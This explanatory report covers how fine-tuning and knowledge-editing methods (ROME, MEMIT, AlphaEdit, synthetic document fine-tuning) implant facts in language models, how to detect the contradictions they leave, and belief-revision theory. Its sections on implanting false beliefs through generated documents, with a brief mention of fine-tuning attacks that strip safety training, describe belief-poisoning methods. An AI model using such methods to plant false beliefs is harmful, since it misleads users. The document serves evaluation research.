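# Detecting contradictions introduced by fine-tuning and knowledge editing in language models

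## How a model's knowledge is updated, and what counts as a contradiction

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The knowledge it gains in training is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Some of that knowledge is wrong and more of it goes out of date, so developers update models after the main training run. They can use fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new text, or knowledge editing, which changes the model's answer about a chosen fact without full retraining. Both methods often get the model to give the new answer, but the rest of its knowledge may contradict that answer. For example, a model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still place it in France, and no step of the update would reveal the contradiction.

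Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An implanted fact is a claim, true or false, that an update was meant to make the model hold. Many experiments implant false facts because the model is unlikely to have been trained on them already, so any change in its answers comes from the update.

### Facts in weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then repeated each run with noise added to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer. They then restored the original internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability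 of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect passed through the MLP modules, the feed-forward blocks in each layer. Meng and colleagues therefore treat such a module as a key-value memory that takes in a pattern of activity for the subject and outputs a pattern carrying the subject's properties.

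A model does not store each fact at a single location. In the larger GPT-J, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that the third to eighth layers all contribute to recalling facts. Earlier research also found that tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) starts from that finding. One fact can also be stored in more than one place. For example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

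Compare a database. Its designer can declare that every building has exactly one city, and that a building's country must match its city's country. The software then refuses any entry that breaks either rule. It can do this because each statement is a separate record, which a query can fetch and compare with the new one. A language model has no records to fetch and no rules to apply, and the numbers that encode the tower's location encode a great many other things as well. (How far this rules out a complete check is a question for later.)

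### Three ways of updating

Ordinary fine-tuning takes in example texts and adjusts the weights to make those texts more probable. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, it maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is a context, $y$ the text that should follow it, and $y_t$ the token at position $t$. Full fine-tuning may move every weight. LoRA, the best-known low-rank adapter, freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, can be very low. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, adapters of rank 4 on two sets of attention matrices cut the file to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But the objective is the same sum over the same training texts. A sentence that appears in none of them,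 such as "The Eiffel Tower is in France", contributes nothing to it, and whether the model's answer there moves is a side effect.

Locate-then-edit methods take triples as input and compute a small change to selected weight matrices. ROME (Meng et al.) edits one fact by changing one MLP matrix $W$ in three steps.

1. Find the key. The method runs the model on the subject's name after about 50 short random prefixes, reads the activity entering $W$ at the subject's last token, and averages it. The result is a vector $k_*$ that stands for "Eiffel Tower".
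2. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome". A second term in the objective holds the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower does not stop being a tower.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

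The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edited layer stores the new association. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer ordinarily receives. Including it in the update keeps the overall change to the layer's outputs for those keys as small as possible. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same vector.

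MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It does not allow a batch to contain two edits with the same subject and relation but different objects, so one batch cannot make Michael Jordan both a baseball player and a footballer. The rule compares edits only with each other, not with what the model already stores. It would also allow a batch that put the Eiffel Tower in the city of Rome and the country of Spain, since those are different relations.

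*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) goes furthest in protecting old knowledge. It collects the keys of 100,000 triples sampled from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and multiplies each update $\Delta$ by a projection $P$ chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. The layer's output for every protected key therefore stays the same, though only approximately in practice, because the method treats small eigenvalues as zero. This guards against damage to old knowledge but can leave contradictions. If a protected triple links Paris to the Eiffel Tower as its best-known landmark, and an edit moves the tower to another city, the projection preserves the link even though the edit makes it false.

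Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on many generated documents written as if the new fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world where the fact is true. A language model then proposes kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), drafts ideas for individual documents of each kind, writes them out and revises them. The researchers put a marker at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the trained model brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. In their standard run, they fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with LoRA on 40,000 documents and as many web pages, one fact at a time, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the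 prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact and a single pass over them.

This approach comes nearest of the three to dealing with conflicts, because the universe context can settle some of the new fact's consequences in advance. For example, if the fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the context can state whether the length of Earth's year changes. But this only reconciles the fact with a written description of the world. No step checks the fact against what this particular model already believes, and the training objective again covers only the training texts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that the model would do the reconciling itself. They see no reason why a little supervised training on input–output pairs should trigger any belief-revision process the model learned earlier.

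### What the standard scores measure

Evaluations of knowledge editing use three scores, whose names vary slightly. Efficacy measures success on the edited prompt, and generalisation measures success on paraphrases of it. Specificity, or locality, measures whether answers that should stay the same do so. A question that checks this is called a locality test.

Most of the questions come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. The version of zsRE, a question-answering set, that Meng and colleagues used has 10,000 records, each with a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Because the unrelated fact could be about anything, it seldom reveals damage from a single edit. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on the unrelated facts before editing, and between 23% and 25% after editing with each method tested. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement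 to which the model initially assigns a low probability, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer remains right. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, a neighbouring subject would be the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris. An edit counts as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one.

The scores separate methods well, as these results for single edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact show (percentages of prompts, from Meng and colleagues):

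| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Newer methods keep scores on edited prompts and their paraphrases high over long runs of edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and measured 99.3% on the edited prompts and 93.4% on paraphrases, close to the original claims. However, specificity fell from 89.5% to 69.0%.

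A model that scored 100% on all three measures would prefer Rome to Paris in the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and it would keep the Louvre in Paris. It could still answer "France" when asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, since no score includes that question. On LLaMA2-7B, Cao and colleagues found ROME correct on 99% of edited facts but on only 20% and 4% of two sets of consequence tests, questions whose right answer changes because the edited fact changed. A wrong answer on these tests is not always a contradiction, since it may be merely irrelevant, but the results do show how little the headline score covers. Efficacy also only compares two probabilities, so a model that gives Rome 2% and Paris 1% passes.

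### Five kinds of contradiction

A contradiction is a set of two or more claims the model holds that cannot all be true. According to the forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, language models "don't have crisp beliefs we can easily check", but rather a collection of belief-like tendencies. This report uses "belief" to mean a claim that the model treats as true across questions, tasks and wordings, without implying anything about whether models have minds. A model that gives different answers to different wordings of a question has no settled belief by that standard, but its answers still contradict each other.

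The Eiffel Tower, also the demonstration on the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, can illustrate each kind. In this example, an update has changed the tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome.

An edited model can contradict itself between paraphrases. For example, it might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" but answer "Paris" to "Where would I find the Eiffel Tower?" The 48.7% in the table reflects this failure across many edits. Nearly every edit worked on its own prompt, but in about half the paraphrases the old object was still at least as probable as the new one. When Meng and colleagues used the same constrained fine-tuning to implant the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he developed vaccines under one prompt and that he discovered radium under another.

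An edited model can contradict a consequence of the new fact. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may give Rome as the tower's city but France as its country. These answers contradict each other only if the model also places Rome in Italy, so a tester needs to check that before counting a contradiction. The reversed statement is also a consequence of the fact, and the edit may not change it. The same model may still name the Eiffel Tower when the prompt asks for the most famous landmark in Paris.

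A model can affirm both an edited claim and its negation. For example, it might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but also answer "yes" to "Is it false that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?" Slocum and colleagues saw something similar in a model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage stating it.

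A new edit can also contradict an earlier one, for example if a previous update had given the tower's country as Spain. The model may then hold both implanted facts. Methods that protect earlier edits make this more likely. AlphaEdit, for instance, penalises any disturbance to the keys of earlier edits but doesn't compare what those edits assert. Models can also forget earlier edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that earlier edits are lost as new ones are made, with MEMIT losing almost three times fewer than ROME. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. A fully forgotten edit no longer contradicts anything, but one that survives only under some wordings might.

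A contradiction can arise between what the model says and what it represents internally. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model may consistently answer "Rome" while a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on its internal activations to predict whether it represents a statement as true, still marks "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true. Cao and colleagues found a mechanism that could produce such cases. When they traced successful edits, they found the model's components jointly suppressing the original answer, which need not erase it. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that old and new knowledge coexist after an edit, and subtracts a component tied to the old fact while inserting the new one. On Llama 3, with 10,000 CounterFact edits, adding this step to an existing editor raised success on paraphrases from 79.2% to 83.6% but lowered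 locality by two points. The improvement fits the premise, but it is only indirect evidence about what knowledge remains in the model.

### Introduced contradictions

Finding any of these five in an updated model is not enough alone to show that the update caused it, because unedited models also give answers that shift with the wording of a question. An introduced contradiction is one that is present after an update and absent from the same model before it. Detecting one requires asking the model the same questions under the same settings before and after the update. A contradiction that appears in both sets of answers is inherited. If it appears only in the earlier set, the update has repaired it.

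In the Curie experiment, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the ROME edit. Without the earlier set, a tester could easily mistake this for damage spreading from one scientist to another. Two other editing methods did change the model's description of Millikan, to a medical scientist.

Some cases are hard to classify even when both sets are known. Before an update, a model might hold that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and also that it is in Belgium. After the edit, it holds that the tower is in Rome and also in Belgium. The second pair of claims is new, so the definition counts the contradiction as introduced, even though the model was already inconsistent about the tower's location. Counting contradictory pairs would attribute one new contradiction to the update, while counting subjects with inconsistent claims would show no change.

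## Deciding what the updated model ought to believe

If a model is edited to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it could still place the tower in France without contradiction by also believing that Rome is in France, but it would be badly wrong about geography. A tester therefore needs a standard for which old beliefs should change to fit a new one. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this question, called belief revision, since the 1980s.

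### The AGM postulates

The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out in full. Beliefs are sentences in a formal language, and an agent's belief set $K$ contains everything that follows from it, written $K = Cn(K)$. An agent that believes the tower is in Paris and Paris is in France counts as believing the tower is in France. No person or model draws every such conclusion. The philosopher Isaac Levi reads $K$ as what the agent is committed to believing, which may be more than it actually believes.

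Expansion, $K + p$, adds a sentence $p$ with all its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and enough else that $p$ no longer follows. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and keeps the result consistent, and it combines the other two operations:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

The agent first gives up whatever implies that $p$ is false, then adds $p$. Six basic postulates govern revision. In the table, $p$ is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and $K$ contains the usual geographical facts plus the rule that nothing stands in two cities or two countries.

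| Postulate | In symbols | In words | For this edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K * p = Cn(K * p)$ | The revised set contains all its consequences. | If the model still places Rome in Italy, it must place the tower in Italy. |
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | The revised set contains the new belief. | The model must place the tower in Rome. |
| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | Revision adds nothing beyond what $p$ and the old beliefs jointly imply. | No limit, because $p$ conflicts with $K$ and a contradiction implies every sentence. |
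| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | If no old belief rules out $p$, the agent loses nothing. | No limit, because $K$ rules out Rome. A model with no idea where the tower was should lose no old belief. |
| Consistency | $K * p$ is consistent if $p$ is | A consistent input never produces a contradiction. | The model must not place the tower in both Rome and Paris while holding that nothing stands in two cities. |
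| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q$ is a logical truth, then $K * p = K * q$ | Equivalent inputs have the same result. | Teaching "It is false that the tower is not in Rome" must have the same effect. |

These rules are weak when an edit conflicts with old beliefs. A model that kept only the belief that the tower is in Rome, and what follows from it, would satisfy all six. To prevent this loss, the theory ranks beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", roughly how useful each one is in inquiry. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first, so it gives up a single factual statement before a law of nature.

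In the tower edit, two groups of old beliefs each imply that the tower is not in Rome. One is that the tower is in Paris and nothing stands in two cities. The other is that the tower is in France, Rome is in Italy and nothing stands in two countries. The agent has to give up at least one belief from each group. If the ranking puts the location of cities above the location of one building, the tower ends up in Italy. If it puts "The tower is in France" above "Rome is in Italy", Rome ends up in France, and the postulates allow that too. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory gives little guidance on where to get such a ranking. Revision is also co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm performs it quickly in every case.

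Even a full list of the model's beliefs would not give us the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Neither has made a mistake, and the same could be true of two models that give identical answers before an edit and different ones afterwards.

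### What the Bayesian standard adds

In AGM theory an agent either believes a sentence or does not. Bayesian theories work with credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, credences must obey the laws of probability and must change by conditionalization. Conditionalization means that after an agent learns some evidence, its credence in any claim should equal the credence it previously gave that claim on the supposition that the evidence was true.

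Bayesian updating covers cases that logic alone doesn't settle. If an edit changes a person's place of study to a school of architecture, it doesn't logically imply anything about their job, but the model's credence that they are an architect should rise. Bayesian updating also needs no separate ranking of beliefs, since the earlier credences determine which ones to give up. Hase and colleagues treat it as the gold standard because Bayesian agents can systematically outperform others in prediction games such as betting. They built an artificial world in which they could compute the exact Bayesian answer to an edit.

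For an ordinary model, the right answer depends on credences that the tester has not measured. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs and illustrate it with the raven paradox. Suppose every raven seen so far is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. If that object turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are certainly black. If billions of objects were still unseen, the same apple would be almost no evidence about ravens. Two agents with different background beliefs can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same observation. An odd answer after an edit may come from a faulty update or from an unusual background belief. In 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked which.

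### A worked case: Obama and Trudeau

Even a simple new fact can be true in several different ways. Hase and colleagues ask what should follow if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Assume that it previously held that Obama is American, that Trudeau is Canadian and that each person has one nationality. The possible outcomes include these:

| Beliefs after the edit | What the model gave up | Verdict |
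|---|---|---|
| Both are American | Trudeau is Canadian | One choice among several |
| Both are Canadian | Obama is American | One choice among several |
| Both are French | Both old nationalities | Consistent, but a larger change than necessary |
| Both are American or both Canadian, undecided which | Certainty about each man | Consistent |
| Obama is American, and Trudeau is both Canadian and American | One nationality per person | Consistent |
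| Obama is American, Trudeau is Canadian, and they are compatriots | Nothing | Contradiction |

To find the contradiction, a tester has to ask for both men's nationalities and compare the answers, since "American" and "Canadian" are each consistent with some answer about the other man. Credences have to be compared too. If the model is certain that the men are compatriots with one nationality each, its credence that Obama is American must equal its credence that Trudeau is. Two credences of 0.7 are coherent, as are two of 0.2, but 0.95 and 0.05 are not.

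Further questions can reveal that a seemingly acceptable choice contradicts the model's other answers. For example, a model might give both men's nationality as Canadian but still answer that Obama was president of the United States and that only Americans can be president. A tester who asked only about the two nationalities would miss the contradiction.

Choosing the most likely of the consistent outcomes is harder. One version of AGM theory picks the possible worlds closest to the old beliefs, an idea related to David Lewis's work on counterfactuals. Hase and colleagues object that it is often unclear which worlds are closer. The Bayesian method gives an answer but is sensitive to small doubts. Suppose the model's credences were 0.99 that Obama is American and 0.01 that he is Canadian, and 0.98 that Trudeau is Canadian and 0.02 that he is American. If these are independent, "both American"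 starts at 0.0198 and "both Canadian" at 0.0098. Learning that the men are compatriots rules out the other combinations, so "both American" rises to about 67%. If the two small doubts were swapped, it would rise to only about 33%. A tester would have to measure credences of one or two per cent reliably to say which answer is right.

Such cases are common, because any edit that denies an old fact without replacing it produces them. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

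### Missing context and limits on revision

An edit request in the standard datasets is a prompt and a target, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". It lacks the speaker, source and supporting evidence that people use to decide what a surprising claim implies. Hase and colleagues point out that the source also affects whether a model should accept the claim. Developers want it to accept a trusted correction but may want it to resist a user's falsehood or a fine-tuning attack that strips out its safety training. Editing evaluations do not distinguish these cases.

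The same dispute exists in the formal theory, where Success is the most controversial postulate. In Makinson's "screened revision", for example, the agent accepts an input only if it is consistent with a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision. ROME has no such screen and writes whatever association the user requests.

Missing context matters even more over a series of edits. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, discuss a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Two witnesses report that two coins, each in its own box, lie heads up. Two more reliable witnesses then report that both lie tails up. Finally, the most reliable witness reports that the first coin lies heads up. Under one proposed rule for repeated revision, the last report cancels everything in the previous one, so the belief about the second coin also goes back to heads, although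 the last witness never mentioned that coin. This is a mistake if the coins and reports are independent, but it may be reasonable if they are correlated. A sequence of fact triples does not specify whether the facts or their sources are independent.

Some edits have consequences that nobody can work out. A fully corrigible model, one that people can modify in any way they want, would accept even the claim that the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether that model should then believe that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or how its history of the solar system should change. Hase and colleagues want to test editing methods on such claims because they are the hardest cases, but there are no known correct answers to score the results against.

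Making beliefs coherent takes computation, and an agent that worked through every consequence of every observation would never do anything else. People stop after a reasonable amount of thought. An edit that uses little computation may therefore have to leave some contradictions, and Hase and colleagues recommend comparing editing methods that use equal amounts of computation. They knew of no research that had done so.

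### Problems with the answer key

Even when an edit has clear consequences, a tester has to label them. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. The probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change, but Hase and colleagues note that few people could say by how much and that experts might reasonably disagree. Averaging the experts' judgments can make the label worse, because if half say 0.1 and half say 0.9, the average of 0.5 matches nobody's view.

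Other test items have no definite answer. One dataset used in editing research labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, though the claim depends on which expenses count. CounterFact gives "actor" as the correct answer for Tom Hanks's profession, while a web search lists 13. A model edited to say he is a lawyer can still call him an actor without contradicting itself, because a person can be both.

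The right test also depends on the model. Most evaluations change a true belief into a false one, but developers usually want to correct errors. Earlier research found that correcting a model's mistake is harder than implanting a falsehood. To test corrections, a researcher must first find what the model gets wrong, and as models improve, the remaining errors lie in subjects where labels are hardest to obtain. Hase and colleagues suggest using events that occurred after the training data ends, or inducing errors and then correcting them. Recent events may not represent old, entrenched misunderstandings, and a test with induced errors depends on how the researcher induced them.

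### Fixing the consequences in advance

Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity by specifying which old beliefs stay true throughout an edit. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls this set of beliefs the deduction anchor, and calls everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together the editing boundary. For the tower edit, if the anchor contains "Rome is in Italy", it follows that the tower is in Italy, and putting Rome in France is a contradiction. If the anchor instead contains "The tower is in France", it follows that Rome is in France, and putting the tower in Italy is a contradiction.

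Liu and colleagues argue that existing work does not state its anchor and assumes one of two bad ones. If the anchor is empty, the edit implies little beyond its own paraphrases, so the tower's country is undecided and old beliefs that indirectly conflict with the edit stay in place. If the anchor contains every belief that does not contradict the edit on its own, both "Rome is in Italy" and "The tower is in France" survive, and together they contradict the edit.

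In one experiment, researchers took pairs of cities, A and B, in different countries and put the statement "A is located near to B" before a question about which country A is in. The models became less certain of the answer. This is weak evidence of a defect, since cities in different countries can be near each other and some loss of certainty may be the right response to a strange claim.

Their solution replaces the bare fact with a description of an event that makes it true. GPT-3.5 writes the event and five questions, including one that the event doesn't settle, for which the right answer is "I don't know". For the tower, the event might be that engineers dismantle it and rebuild it in Rome. It follows that the tower is now in Italy, that Rome has not moved, and that the tower was still in Paris in 1900. LLaMA2-7B-Chat's answers were more certain when it was given the event than when it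 was given only the fact.

However, the event only implies the anchor, so a reader (or GPT-3.5) must still infer which beliefs survive. The model's greater certainty does not show that its answers are right. Liu and colleagues also first discard edits that could not happen as future events, which removes many of the cases whose consequences are least clear. The undecidable questions are still useful, because a tester can use them to penalise a model for inventing an answer as well as for contradicting one.

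The universe context in synthetic document fine-tuning goes further because it can state consequences outright, and a model that departs from one of them contradicts its own training material. But the context settles only what it mentions, and a few paragraphs cannot cover every consequence. For example, Slocum and colleagues found that an implanted inverse cube law of gravity also affected a model's estimates of the chance of finding exoplanets. To score answers, they have a second language model judge whether each one better fits the implanted fact or the true one, and they skip answers that do not clearly fit either. This is reasonable for measuring how far a belief spreads, but a test for contradictions would need to examine the skipped answers too.

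### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

All of this assumes that a language model ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that some models should be coherent and others need not be. They distinguish irrational systems, which violate a norm that applies to them, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which no such norm applies.

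They argue that a purely pretrained model has no beliefs in the proper sense, because its internal states have a different purpose. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being a chef has made no error. The model's internal states are for predicting text, and they do this well if the predictions match the training data. That data comes from many writers who contradict each other, so a model that learns it faithfully should reproduce the contradictions, and requiring coherence would work against its purpose.

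If human raters reward truthful answers and developers train the model further on those ratings, truth becomes part of the purpose of its internal states. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so the model's beliefs should then be logically coherent. Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to credences, or degrees of belief, with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. The theorem can be illustrated with the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a model has credence 0.7 that the tower is in Rome and 0.5 that it is not. It scores 0.34 if the tower is in Rome and 0.74 if it isn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth turns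 out to be, so a system that aims at truth should be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think the rule for changing credences applies yet, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model. Developers edit the model from outside. But the model must be coherent afterwards, however it was changed, and that is enough to justify testing it after an update.

They acknowledge two difficulties. Raters reward what they believe is true, and they are sometimes wrong. Also, a model tuned for truthfulness was first trained on inconsistent text, so when it contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent or may have learned its data accurately. Comparing the model before and after the update does not fully separate these two explanations. If the edited model still places the Eiffel Tower in France, its answer conflicts with the edit but matches the millions of words in its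 training data that place the tower there.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues instead that norms can govern how a system expresses confidence and weighs evidence whether or not it has real beliefs, because its outputs affect what people believe. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a condition for having beliefs, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. On their view, a badly inconsistent model would have no belief about the tower, so it would not be violating a norm on beliefs. The view about outputs is enough for detecting contradictions, because a model that tells a user both that the tower is in Rome and that it is in France creates a problem for the user whether or not the model has beliefs.

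Evidence on how coherent models are is mixed. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that models' credences in uncertain claims broke basic rules of probability. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence, whereas it would not lower a Bayesian agent's. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that a single underlying belief state could reconstruct the behaviour of the most capable models across 16 different prompts, with accuracy above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. That result covers a limited set of decision problems, and none of these findings concerns models after an edit.

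### Do models protect core beliefs?

If models had a stable ranking of beliefs, a tester could use it to predict which beliefs an edit should displace. The philosopher W. V. Quine described human knowledge as a web, with logic and general science near the centre and particular observations at the edge. When beliefs conflict, people usually revise those near the edge first. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed another planet, which turned out to be Neptune.

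Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested for this pattern with 1,709 items. Each pairs a general fact, such as "young amphibians live in water", with an observation against it, such as a young amphibian living on land. When asked for the best explanation, models kept the general fact in 61% to 91% of cases and explained the observation by something like a shortage of food. When asked which statement to revise, they often chose the general fact. GPT-4 kept the general fact in 79.5% of cases on the first task but only 15.6% on the second. All five people in a small comparison on the revision task kept general facts more often than GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Part of the drop between tasks may come from the wording, since keeping the fact meant choosing to revise a negative statement such as "There is no misidentification or mistake in observation."

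Kim and Thorne also fine-tuned GPT-2 on denials of general scientific facts and of ordinary facts. By the end, the model had abandoned both kinds about equally often, but it abandoned the general facts sooner. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that the much larger Llama 3.3 70B was most likely to abandon implanted claims under scrutiny when they contradicted basic science or history. Basic facts may be harder to displace because they are central to the model's web of belief or because they appear more often in training text. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

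## Measuring the contradictions the model held before the update

Language models contradict themselves before anyone edits them. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered "Belfast" in every sample when asked where in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway began. When asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, the model answered no. A tester who found those two answers after an update about Belfast could easily blame the update.

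Totals also need to be compared with their values before the update. A test in which 13% of claim pairs contradict each other after an update shows that the model has become less consistent if the figure was 8% before, but more consistent if it was 20%.

### From paraphrases to belief graphs

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. Their test set, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Two examples are "Homeland originally aired on ..." and "Homeland premiered on ...", and a consistent model names the same network in both. For a relation with $n$ patterns, the score is the percentage of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of answers that agree. One differing answer lowers the score a lot. If the model answers "Showtime" for seven of eight patterns and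 "ABC" for the other, 21 of the 28 pairs agree, and the score is 75%.

They score only relations with a single right answer, since a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence and Bulgaria in another is right both times. They also make the task easier by limiting the model to possible answers for the relation. Even so, BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models, scored 61.1%, and 65.2% on facts it got right in at least one wording.

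A baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation scores 100% on consistency but 23.1% on accuracy. An update that pushed a model towards stock answers would therefore look like an improvement to a tester who measured only consistency.

The models originally tested on ParaRel filled gaps in sentences. Most current models write free text, but researchers still compare a model's answers across paraphrases. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised the ParaRel dataset and kept the restriction on answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording but gets wrong when they are paraphrased.

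Paraphrases cannot reveal a conflict between two different facts. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, tested for these with 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". They applied the rules to 85 animals and plants, which gave 12,525 statements for a question-answering model called Macaw to judge true or false. Their measure of inconsistency is

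$$\tau = \frac{\text{rules whose condition the model accepts and whose conclusion it rejects}}{\text{rules whose condition the model accepts}},$$

and consistency is $1-\tau$. The model on its own scored roughly 74%. Most of its errors came from saying yes too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and one of the others was "A poodle is a bathroom." A test made only of questions whose right answer is yes would have missed nearly all of this.

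Kassner and colleagues then added a solver outside the model. It changed stored answers to break as few rules as possible, while weighing each rule against the model's confidence in its answers. Consistency rose to about 95%, and accuracy by 17 points. But the solver also replaced a correct answer with the false claim that a rat is a cat, because rats, like cats, have tails and catch mice.

The rules in BeliefBank come from outside the model. If a model's answers break a rule but also reject it, for example by answering that dogs don't have tails, they are wrong but consistent. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes a later system that addresses this by checking the rules against the model. The system represents the model's answers as a graph of statements, each with a true or false label and a confidence, connected by rules.

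Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, compared the consistency of models before and after an update. The models had only about 100 million weights. In one test, each item paired a claim with a consequence, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain." When the models correctly labeled the claim true, they labeled the consequence correctly 85.6% of the time. A model that labels the consequence false should also label the claim false, but the models did this only 16.5% of the time.

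The forward and backward scores both count the same contradictory answers, in which the model accepts a claim but gets its consequence wrong. The forward score divides that count by the number of claims the model accepted, while the backward score divides it by the much smaller number of consequences the model got wrong. The update can also change the denominator. In BeliefBank, if a model stops accepting that a poodle is a dog, the rules about dogs no longer count toward the poodle's score. Testers should therefore check the same list of claim pairs before and after the update, as well as comparing percentages.

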